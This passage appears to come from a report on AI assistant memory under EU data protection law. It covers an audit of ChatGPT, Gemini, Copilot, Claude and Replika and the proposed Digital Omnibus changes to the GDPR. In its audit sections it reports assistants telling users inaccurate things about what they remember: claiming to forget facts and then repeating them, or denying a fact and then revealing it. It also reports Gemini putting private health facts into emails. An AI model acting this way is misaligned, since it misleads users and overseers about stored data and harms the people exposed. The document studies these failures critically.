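The 7% figure is more informative because the GDPR treats health entries differently from others. Slightly more than half of the participants had at least one entry with special category data. OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked it to.

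GPT-4o also rated whether each entry followed from what the user had written. It rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, though some of the low ratings arose because it didn't have access to files the user had uploaded. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but the same kind of inference from a question about medication would record a diagnosis.

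The two studies make it hard for a provider to argue that users consent to each entry by choosing what to save, though an entry isn't unlawful just because nobody requested it.

Both studies cover only ChatGPT's older saved entries, not the rewritten summary that has since replaced them for most purposes.

### What the providers promise

OpenAI is fairly open about the limits of its controls. Both the memory summary and the list of sources that can appear under a reply may be incomplete. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but doesn't delete it. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the saved memory and the chat it came from, then check the summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps.

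According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. It may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never. But if a human reviewer has looked at a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Google says it disconnects these chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, but they may still not be anonymous, because their content can identify someone.

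Google tells users of its Personal Intelligence feature to remove a fact that came from a connected app by both deleting every chat that contains it and disconnecting the app. If they only delete the chats, Gemini may find the fact in the app again, and if they only disconnect the app, the fact may still be in a chat. If they delete an email in Gmail instead, Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

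Google's privacy notice names consent as the legal ground for Memory in the EU and the UK. But Google announced in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* that the setting was on by default, and heise online and The Decoder reported the same for other Europeans. Unless a separate screen asks people first, a default-on setting isn't consent under *Planet49*.

Anthropic gives users more say over sensitive topics. A user can turn on a setting that lets Claude save information about these topics, and Anthropic then displays a notice each time Claude does so. The setting doesn't apply to earlier chats. Claude is not supposed to store government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status at all.

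Microsoft's Copilot lets users delete conversations and individual saved facts. Replika's policy, according to Jarin and colleagues, largely leaves it to users to avoid sharing personal information.

Most of these companies also offer a private mode, which would have suited Hanneke's question about coffee but doesn't help with an ordinary chat that the user later regrets. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. Anthropic leaves "incognito" chats out of the user's history and out of later searches by Claude.

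### How the FORGETMENOT audit worked

In November 2026, Jarin and colleagues published the first audit to compare the memory controls of several commercial assistants. They tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika.

The researchers invented two people and gave each 83 facts in 11 categories, including jobs, diet, bank details, illnesses and drug use. They chose rare but plausible values, so if an assistant later named the right illness, it had almost certainly got it from the account rather than from general knowledge or a guess.

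Software then typed about 13 conversations for each invented person. In each conversation, the person asked for ordinary help, such as with a letter or a budget, and mentioned facts from one category without asking the assistant to remember anything. The researchers also pasted text into a second set of accounts and found that pasted text can make an assistant store things the user never meant it to keep.

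They then questioned the assistants under three settings:

- all memory on
- past chats deleted, but saved memory kept
- both deleted

The researchers waited 48 hours after deletion before questioning the assistants. Under each setting, they checked the memory page, asked what the assistant remembered in general, and asked about each fact ("Do you remember my…?"). They also made indirect requests, such as a task that required the fact. They ran the whole procedure three times, in about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

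A language model, GPT-4.1, compared the answers with the invented facts. The researchers checked it on 500 answers that two people had labelled, and it matched their labels on 99% of them. That is accurate enough to rely on the large differences in the results, but not the smallest ones.

### What the memory page leaves out

The table shows how many of the 83 facts the researchers found in the first set of accounts after deleting the chats but keeping the saved memory. A fact counts as found if it came up at least once.

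| Assistant | On the memory page | When asked what it remembers | When asked about each fact | By any of these methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% | 34% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% | 40% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% | 31% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% | 59% |

Jarin and colleagues summarise this as a gap of around 20%, meaning that the memory page showed, on average, 21 percentage points fewer of the 83 facts than the assistant revealed when they asked about each one. The average page showed 21% of the facts, while the researchers found 49% using all their methods, so a user who relied on the page would have seen less than half of what the researchers found.

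Results varied widely between assistants. The memory pages of Gemini and Copilot showed none of the facts. Claude's memory page and its answers to specific questions each covered 21 facts, but the researchers found 26 in total, so no single method was complete even for Claude. Copilot denied knowing one persona's date of birth, then gave it when asked indirectly.

Hanneke therefore can't rely on asking "What do you remember about me?" to find the thyroid line. She would have to ask specifically about her health, and most people wouldn't think to do that unless they already suspected the assistant had stored health information.

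The researchers couldn't look inside the companies' systems, so they inferred what was stored from what the assistants wrote. This method can overestimate what is stored, or underestimate it if an assistant refuses to reveal a stored fact. Gemini cited privacy or safety policies in about 27% of its answers to the indirect requests, more than any other assistant, so it may have stored more than the table shows.

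A fact missing from the memory page may come from a chat that the user has deleted but the company hasn't yet removed from its servers, rather than from a hidden memory. Hanneke would be equally surprised either way, but a hidden memory raises questions of transparency and access, while a leftover chat raises a question of erasure.

The invented people also revealed far more in 13 conversations than most users would. ChatGPT's 81% shows that it can retain almost any kind of fact, including facts about health and finances, but the figure isn't an estimate of how much ChatGPT retains about an ordinary person.

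### What came back after deletion

The next table shows the share of all answers that contained the correct fact. These figures are lower than those in the previous table because the previous table shows only whether each fact came up at least once.

| Assistant | Specific questions, saved memory kept | Specific questions, everything deleted | Indirect requests, everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
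| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Replika | About 26% | 13.4% | 12.1% |

Deleting saved memory worked well for Claude and Gemini, halved the rate at which Replika revealed personal information, and made almost no difference for Copilot. After deletion, ChatGPT still revealed that a persona had ulcerative colitis, was estranged from their parents and had been approved for a US work visa, a combination it is unlikely to have guessed. Replika revealed information about mental health in about 69% of its answers on that subject.

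Jarin and colleagues conclude that all five assistants leaked facts after deletion, but the evidence for Claude in these accounts is very thin. With 83 facts, two people and three rounds, there were about 500 answers to specific questions, so Claude's 0.6% leak rate is only three answers. GPT-4.1's 1% error rate in labelling could account for those. In the second set of accounts, Claude's rate was 5.0% and Gemini's was 7.9%, both too high for labelling errors alone to explain.

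Some of those answers could still be guesses. An assistant is unlikely to guess a rare illness, but it can often guess someone's gender or marital status correctly. A control account that had never received the facts would have shown how often this happened, but the researchers don't describe one.

Asking the questions may also have raised the rates. Each correct answer put the fact back in the assistant's chat history, where the assistant could find it in the next round. The researchers don't mention clearing these chats between questions. This can't explain how a fact first reappeared after deletion, but one leftover fact could have produced several leaks.

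Timing is the main uncertainty for ChatGPT. The researchers waited 48 hours, but OpenAI allows itself 30 days to remove deleted chats. OpenAI was also replacing ChatGPT's memory system during the audit. It began with paying American users on 4 June and promised to include free users over the following weeks, so the test accounts may have changed systems partway through. The researchers deleted all chats and saved memories, but they don't mention the new summary, which has its own delete button.

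The other results have similar problems. Gemini's option to delete all memories wasn't available, so the researchers could only repeat the steps for deleting chats. Its rate still fell from 10.3% to zero, which suggests that time or chance mattered as much as the control did. Copilot's rate fell from 23.8% to 1.9% in the second set of accounts, although the researchers used the same delete button. They don't describe how they deleted Replika's memories, though they do for the other four assistants.

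The audit used only two invented people, so it can't reliably rank the assistants or estimate how often deletion fails for users in general. But one clear failure is enough to show that a control is unreliable, and the audit found several. Anthropic introduced its controls for sensitive topics in August, after the testing ended, so the audit doesn't show whether those work.

Ohrimenko gives simpler examples of how deletion can fail. ChatGPT said it would forget a fact, then repeated it in its next answer. Copilot said it would not retain a fact that the user had removed from the saved memories, then used it again because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, a user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the remaining replies made it obvious where the user lived. These users had left part of their chat history in place, so the examples explain why partial deletion fails, but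 not why ChatGPT remembered an illness after the researchers had deleted everything.

Ohrimenko told the companies about these examples, and they acknowledged the reports. Jarin and colleagues don't mention any response from the companies to their audit.

### Private facts in emails

The audit also tested whether an assistant would put remembered facts into an email to someone else. Mireshghallah and colleagues had already measured such leaks by giving models a list of invented facts, but this test used a commercial product with its own memory. The test covered only Gemini, because the other assistants didn't send emails by themselves during the experiments.

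Gemini revealed remembered facts in 31.9% of its responses. The researchers counted a fact only if nobody had mentioned it in the current conversation, so Gemini must have got it from memory. Over the whole test, 59 of the 83 facts (71%) reached an email recipient at least once, including a home address, heavy drinking, and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Gemini revealed only 10% of identifiers such as passport numbers.

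The researchers wrote their requests to test whether such leaks were possible, and used the second set of accounts, with all memory on. The 31.9% therefore doesn't mean that Gemini leaks private facts in a third of ordinary emails. But the test does show that a filter for identity numbers is not enough. Hanneke would still mind if her assistant told Joost about her thyroid, even if it kept her passport number secret.

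Google warns users that Gemini may make mistakes "like making purchases or sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly". The warning is honest, but it doesn't relieve Google of its duty to protect personal data. Under Article 32, its security measures must be appropriate to the risk, which is high for an agent that can read someone's mailbox and send emails. If a leak results from a breach of security, Google must normally report it to the data protection authority within 72 hours. A court might not regard an email that reveals too much as a breach of security, since Hanneke asked the assistant to write to Joost, though not about her health.

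### From a failed control to a breach

None of these tests proves that a company broke the GDPR. The people in the audit were invented, so they have no data protection rights. They also had American details such as Social Security numbers, and the European versions of these products can differ. For example, when free Gemini users got memory of past chats in February 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users in Europe would have to wait.

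| Finding | Duty under the GDPR | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT stored health information unasked | Explicit consent for health data | A user in the EU who never gave it |
| Memory pages left out stored facts | Transparency, and a full copy on request | A formal access request whose answer leaves them out too |
| Facts came back after deletion | Erasure without undue delay | The same facts coming back after the company's own deadline, with no exception to justify it |
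| Gemini put private facts into emails | Security and purpose limitation | Leaks in ordinary use that reasonable safeguards would have prevented |

The third row comes closest to proof. A company that confirmed a deletion and still used the data two months later would have few arguments left. If an assistant falsely tells users that it has forgotten something, the company may also be failing in its duty of transparency, whatever the deadline for deletion.

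A data protection authority can order a company to hand over its deletion logs and provide access to its systems, so the authority wouldn't have to rely on asking the assistant questions. Under the accountability principle, the company would have to show that its controls work. The audit gives an authority good reason to ask for that evidence, particularly about ChatGPT, Copilot and Replika.

Hanneke can run a rough test herself. She could delete the thyroid line and every chat that led to it, wait a little over a month, then ask for help with another work trip. If the assistant again suggested a hotel near a pharmacy, she would have grounds for a complaint, though not proof. She shouldn't ask it about her thyroid, because the question would put the topic back into the chat history.

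## What would the proposed changes to the GDPR alter?

If Hanneke complained today that her assistant still remembered the thyroid line, the Dutch authority would apply the current GDPR. The EU is negotiating changes, including an article specifically for AI, but none is law yet.

### Where the reform stands

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The package has two parts, which MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as separate files. COM(2025) 836 amends the AI Act, and COM(2025) 837 amends the GDPR and other laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity.

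The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act passed quickly. Parliament approved it in June 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced, and the member states gave their final approval the same month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It has been in force since July and, among other things, postpones some of the AI Act's deadlines. News that "the Digital Omnibus is in force" refers to this part, which does not change the GDPR.

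The data protection part is still under negotiation. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU, which is unrelated to the Council of Europe and its draft guidelines. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes the position, document ST 14756/26, as a 179-page mandate for talks with Parliament.

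Those talks can't begin until Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, the two members in charge are working through more than 1,500 amendments. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, refuses any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wants real deregulation. Their joint draft report in June largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

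The final text could therefore look quite different, especially since the Council has already changed direction on AI once in its drafts. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states had rejected the AI article. The May draft still omitted the article, but Tar and Newman (2026) found new wording in the draft suggesting that AI could rely on legitimate interest. By September, the draft included a full AI article again.

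Four of the proposals matter most for user models.

| Subject | Present law | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible case by case, with no special rule | Article 88c names it as a possible basis and adds an unconditional right to object | Article 88bis names it as a possible basis and refers to the ordinary right to object |
| Health and other sensitive data in AI | Forbidden without an exception such as explicit consent | A new exception for data the company tried to keep out | A similar exception for incidental leftovers |
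| Pseudonymised data | Personal for whoever can identify the person | A new definition of personal data spells this out | The definition stays, and a new Article 25a covers pseudonymised data |
| Access requests | The company may refuse if they are "manifestly unfounded or excessive" | It may also refuse if the person abuses the right for other purposes | It may refuse unfounded or excessive requests more easily |

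### Does "operation" include building a user model?

Under the Commission's Article 88c, a company could process personal data "in the context of the development and operation of an AI system" or an AI model "for legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which already contains the legitimate interest test. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the Council's Article 88bis in nearly the same terms. Under both, a company that passed the test would not need consent for this processing.

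"Development" clearly covers training the shared model on Hanneke's chats and would also cover fitting an adapter to them. "Operation" is harder to interpret because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act defines it.

In ordinary language, to operate a system is to run it, and the assistant extracts notes, merges them overnight and retrieves them later while it runs. The proposal also takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, as a passage quoted by the Council of European Dentists, or CED (2026), shows. That definition mentions systems that adapt after deployment and systems that produce recommendations, so it fairly well describes a video site that keeps adjusting Hanneke's vector *u*.

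However, the Commission seems to have been thinking mainly of training. Its safeguards refer to choosing data sources, to training and testing, and to data that a model happens to retain, but not to a profile that grows with each conversation. A provider can also run an assistant with memory switched off, so memory is arguably an extra feature and not part of operating the system.

The wider reading is probably right, because nothing in the word "operation" excludes memory. But the point about the off switch still helps Hanneke, because it is relevant to necessity. Her memory file could fall under the article and still fail the necessity test, because the provider doesn't need everything in it.

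The article would change little for most of her entries. The note that she likes short emails is probably lawful already. The thyroid line is health data, so a legal basis under Article 6 isn't enough for it. The article could matter for the note about Joost taking credit for her work, because the balance there is close. An undecided authority might take the new article as a sign that EU lawmakers regard running an AI product as a weighty interest.

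### Which Article 5 principles would still apply

The GDPR's data protection principles would all still apply. The proposed AI article, Article 88bis, deals only with the legal basis, which is one part of the principle of lawfulness, fairness and transparency. The provider would still have to name a purpose more specific than "operating AI", delete notes it no longer needs, and correct its note about the thyroid tablets once Hanneke explained whose they were. In *Schrems v Meta*, the limit on how much data a company may aggregate did not depend on the legal basis, so a provider relying on Article 88bis couldn't keep every chat forever.

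The principles would also apply within the legitimate interest test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, finalised on 10 November, require companies to take Article 5 into account when they judge whether processing is necessary. A provider that stored far more than it needed could therefore lose its legal basis as well as breach data minimisation. The guidelines also require the company to assess and document all this before processing starts, and to have an interest that is real and present rather than speculative. A provider could not justify a nightly merging process on the grounds that it might find a use for the data later.

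The Commission wanted to loosen purpose limitation for scientific research. According to Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), the proposal would treat further processing for research as compatible with the original purpose and introduce a new definition of research. Under that proposal, a provider might have called training on old chats "research" and skipped the compatibility test. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council's first draft dropped the attempt to expand the definition.

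### Is it a general permission for AI?

The privacy group noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that the text would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful and would assume a company's interest overrides the user's. Companies could then use everything they have collected over decades, including old chats and data about people who were never their customers. EDRi also opposes the article.

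"Automatically" goes too far because, as Cornelißen explains, the balance against people's interests is part of Article 6(1)(f) and so remains. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, likewise reports that Article 6 stays the legal basis and that the right to object remains. The member states would be unlikely to have referred to the provision that contains the balance if they had wanted to abolish it. The argument about decades of old data also omits the compatibility test, which would still apply to chats that a company collected to answer questions and now wants to use for another purpose.

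But noyb is right that the Council added very little protection. As it points out, Article 88bis refers to Article 21, on the right to object, and Article 24, on the controller's general duty to put the GDPR into practice, which would both apply anyway. The Commission had offered more. Its safeguards included data minimisation, transparency and "an unconditional right to object", according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. In September, Europe's teaching unions complained in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that a leaked Council draft had removed these safeguards, along with protection for children. The reference to Article 21 came later, after several governments asked for it.

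On this point, the Council's text protects Hanneke less than the Commission's proposal does. Under the proposal, she could tell the provider to stop building its model of her and wouldn't have to give a reason. The Council's text would leave her to rely on Article 21, under which she has to give reasons connected with her own situation, and the provider may continue if it can show compelling grounds.

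The Council's text only refers to the right to object in Article 21, which is limited to processing based on legitimate interest or public tasks, so the same limit probably applies. Cornelißen instead reads the text as applying the right to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. That would be a real gain for the person being modelled, who currently can't object to anything the provider does under a contract.

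noyb's deeper worry is that the article would tilt the balance in practice even though the test survives. ETUCE similarly fears a presumption that AI processing is valuable to society. There is something to this. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the Commission itself notes that the balance may more easily favour companies whose training benefits society, for instance through better security or accessibility. A private memory of one woman's sleep and office quarrels can't claim much of that, though, so the tilt should be smaller for user models than for shared ones.

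### What supporters expect

Supporters mostly argue that the changes would increase legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, counts the AI article among the proposal's real gains because it confirms that developers can train models at scale without asking everyone for consent. CERRE believes doubt about this has held back European AI.

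It is unclear how much doubt there was about whether companies could rely on legitimate interest to train AI. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a column from the association of privacy professionals, describes a "reasonably robust assumption" that they already could, since the EDPB had accepted it in some cases in December 2024. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides on the negotiations, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor said in February 2026 that the proposed article was unnecessary. If lawmakers kept it, they wanted clear rules on the assessment, the right to object and transparency. *Digital Omnibus: No Relief for Data Protection in AI* (2026) predicts little practical benefit from the article, because a company would still have to assess the data, the purpose and the risks in each case.

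The argument that the changes would provide legal certainty is stronger for training than for memory. A developer that trains on public web pages can't ask millions of strangers for permission, so it needs to know whether another legal basis is available. An assistant can ask its user for permission because it talks to her every day. Its provider is unsure whether it may keep a particular kind of note about a particular kind of person, and a general article on AI can't resolve that uncertainty.

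Supporters also argue that the changes would make Europe more competitive. Irish minister Thomas Byrne says they will "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomes the package on similar grounds in *Digital omnibus* (2026), but considers it largely an administrative clean-up. Salla says Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. noyb replies that the large American companies would gain most, because they already hold the most data and have the money to use it.

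For user models, noyb has the stronger argument, partly because the right to portability doesn't cover processing based on legitimate interest. If the new article encouraged providers to switch to that basis, Hanneke would lose the right to port her memory file, and a new European provider would find it harder to win her over.

Some governments object on principle, because the GDPR is meant to be technologically neutral and apply the same rules to a card index as to a chatbot. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia warned that a special exception for one technology undermines this neutrality, and Ströbele Romero reports similar objections from Bulgaria and Estonia. The legitimate interest test would still be the same for a card index and a chatbot, but different rules would apply to health data in each.

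### Sensitive data left in by accident

At present, explicit consent is the only realistic exception for a consumer assistant that processes health data. The Commission proposed another, Article 9(2)(k), for developing and operating AI. To rely on it, a company must take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and must remove any it finds in its training data or its model. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the company must instead keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

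The Council kept the idea but, according to Cornelißen, clarified that sensitive data may be present only as an incidental residue and that companies may not collect them on purpose. A company could keep the data only if deleting them was technically impossible, which sounds stricter than "disproportionate effort".

Suppose the provider trains its next shared model on millions of chats, after running a filter to remove messages about illness. The filter misses Hanneke's question about coffee because it doesn't recognise levothyroxine. Under a strict reading of current law, that one message could make the whole dataset unlawful. The new exception would protect the provider, as long as the provider deleted the message on finding it or made sure the model never repeated it.

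The exception shouldn't cover a provider that ran no filter, because that provider would have made no attempt to avoid sensitive data. People tell assistants about their health so often that a provider could hardly claim to be surprised. It is unclear how common sensitive data can be before they stop being "incidental". *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked lawmakers to clarify the exception's scope.

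The exception can't cover the thyroid line, even if "operation" includes memory. The system wrote the line itself, rather than coming across it by accident, and then used it to choose a hotel. A provider that has to keep health data out of its outputs gains nothing from storing the data in a memory that exists to influence them.

The conditions fit live conversations badly for the same reason. If the provider relied on this exception when Hanneke asked about her medicine, it would have to delete her question as soon as the assistant recognised that it was about her health, and couldn't use the question to answer her. Providers would still need explicit consent to handle ordinary questions about health.

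### Pseudonymised data

In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court held that pseudonymised data aren't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. The Commission wanted to write this into Article 4, so that information would not be personal data for a company that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. European Data Protection Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski warned, in a statement White quotes, that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

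The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged and moved part of the idea to the new Article 25a. According to Cornelißen's summary of the article, pseudonymised data aren't personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. If that third party passes the data to someone who can, it is processing personal data. A processor always remains under the GDPR.

The assistant's provider would gain nothing from this for the user model, since it always knows which memory is Hanneke's. The article would matter once her data left the company. An outside database firm that stored her embeddings would stay under the GDPR as a processor. The EDPB's July draft takes the same position, but Article 25a would make that position binding.

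Suppose an independent laboratory held the same embeddings as non-personal data because it couldn't identify her, and an advertising company that could match the codes to its own customers offered to buy the embeddings. Under the Council's text, the GDPR would apply to the laboratory again as soon as it passed them on, so the laboratory would have to find out before selling what the buyer could do with them. Under the Commission's version, the data would not become personal for the laboratory merely because a later recipient might identify someone.

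The two versions also differ on who would clarify the rules for pseudonymised data. The Commission wanted the power to set criteria for when such data stop being personal for a given company. The Council would have the EDPB explain how pseudonymisation and anonymisation should work in practice, which would leave a question about the law's scope to the authorities that enforce it.

### Refusing access requests and reporting leaks

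A company that refuses an access request as unfounded or excessive currently has to prove that it is. The person's motive generally doesn't matter. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist.

The Commission would let companies refuse an access request, or charge a fee for it, if someone "abuses" the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies could also prove more easily that a request was excessive, because they would need only reasonable grounds for believing it was. The Council of the EU also wants to make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, but Cornelißen notes that its press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026), does not specify how far this would go.

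Hanneke should still be able to get her memory file to check what it contains about her health, since the right of access exists for that purpose. She would be less certain to get her old chats if she wanted them as evidence in a dispute with Joost at work. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights, and gives the example of Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

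The changes could also hinder research, because Dash and colleagues relied on people who obtained their ChatGPT data through the right of access and donated it. If a company could call such requests abusive, it could stop outsiders from finding out what its assistant stores about users.

The Commission's explanatory text also describes overly broad and undifferentiated requests as excessive. That standard works for a bank customer who wants one particular letter, but a person asking about a user model often has to request everything because they don't know what the system has inferred. Frequent requests would also be more likely to be treated as excessive, although Hanneke has good reason to ask more than once because the system's memory changes every night.

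The reform would also reduce the number of data breaches reported to authorities. Companies must now report a personal data breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the Council's text, they would have 96 hours and need to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. If a security fault made an assistant mention Hanneke's thyroid in an email to Joost, the provider might judge that the risk to her was real but not high, and tell neither her nor the authority. If the same fault were affecting thousands of other users, the authority would have fewer reports from which to notice it.
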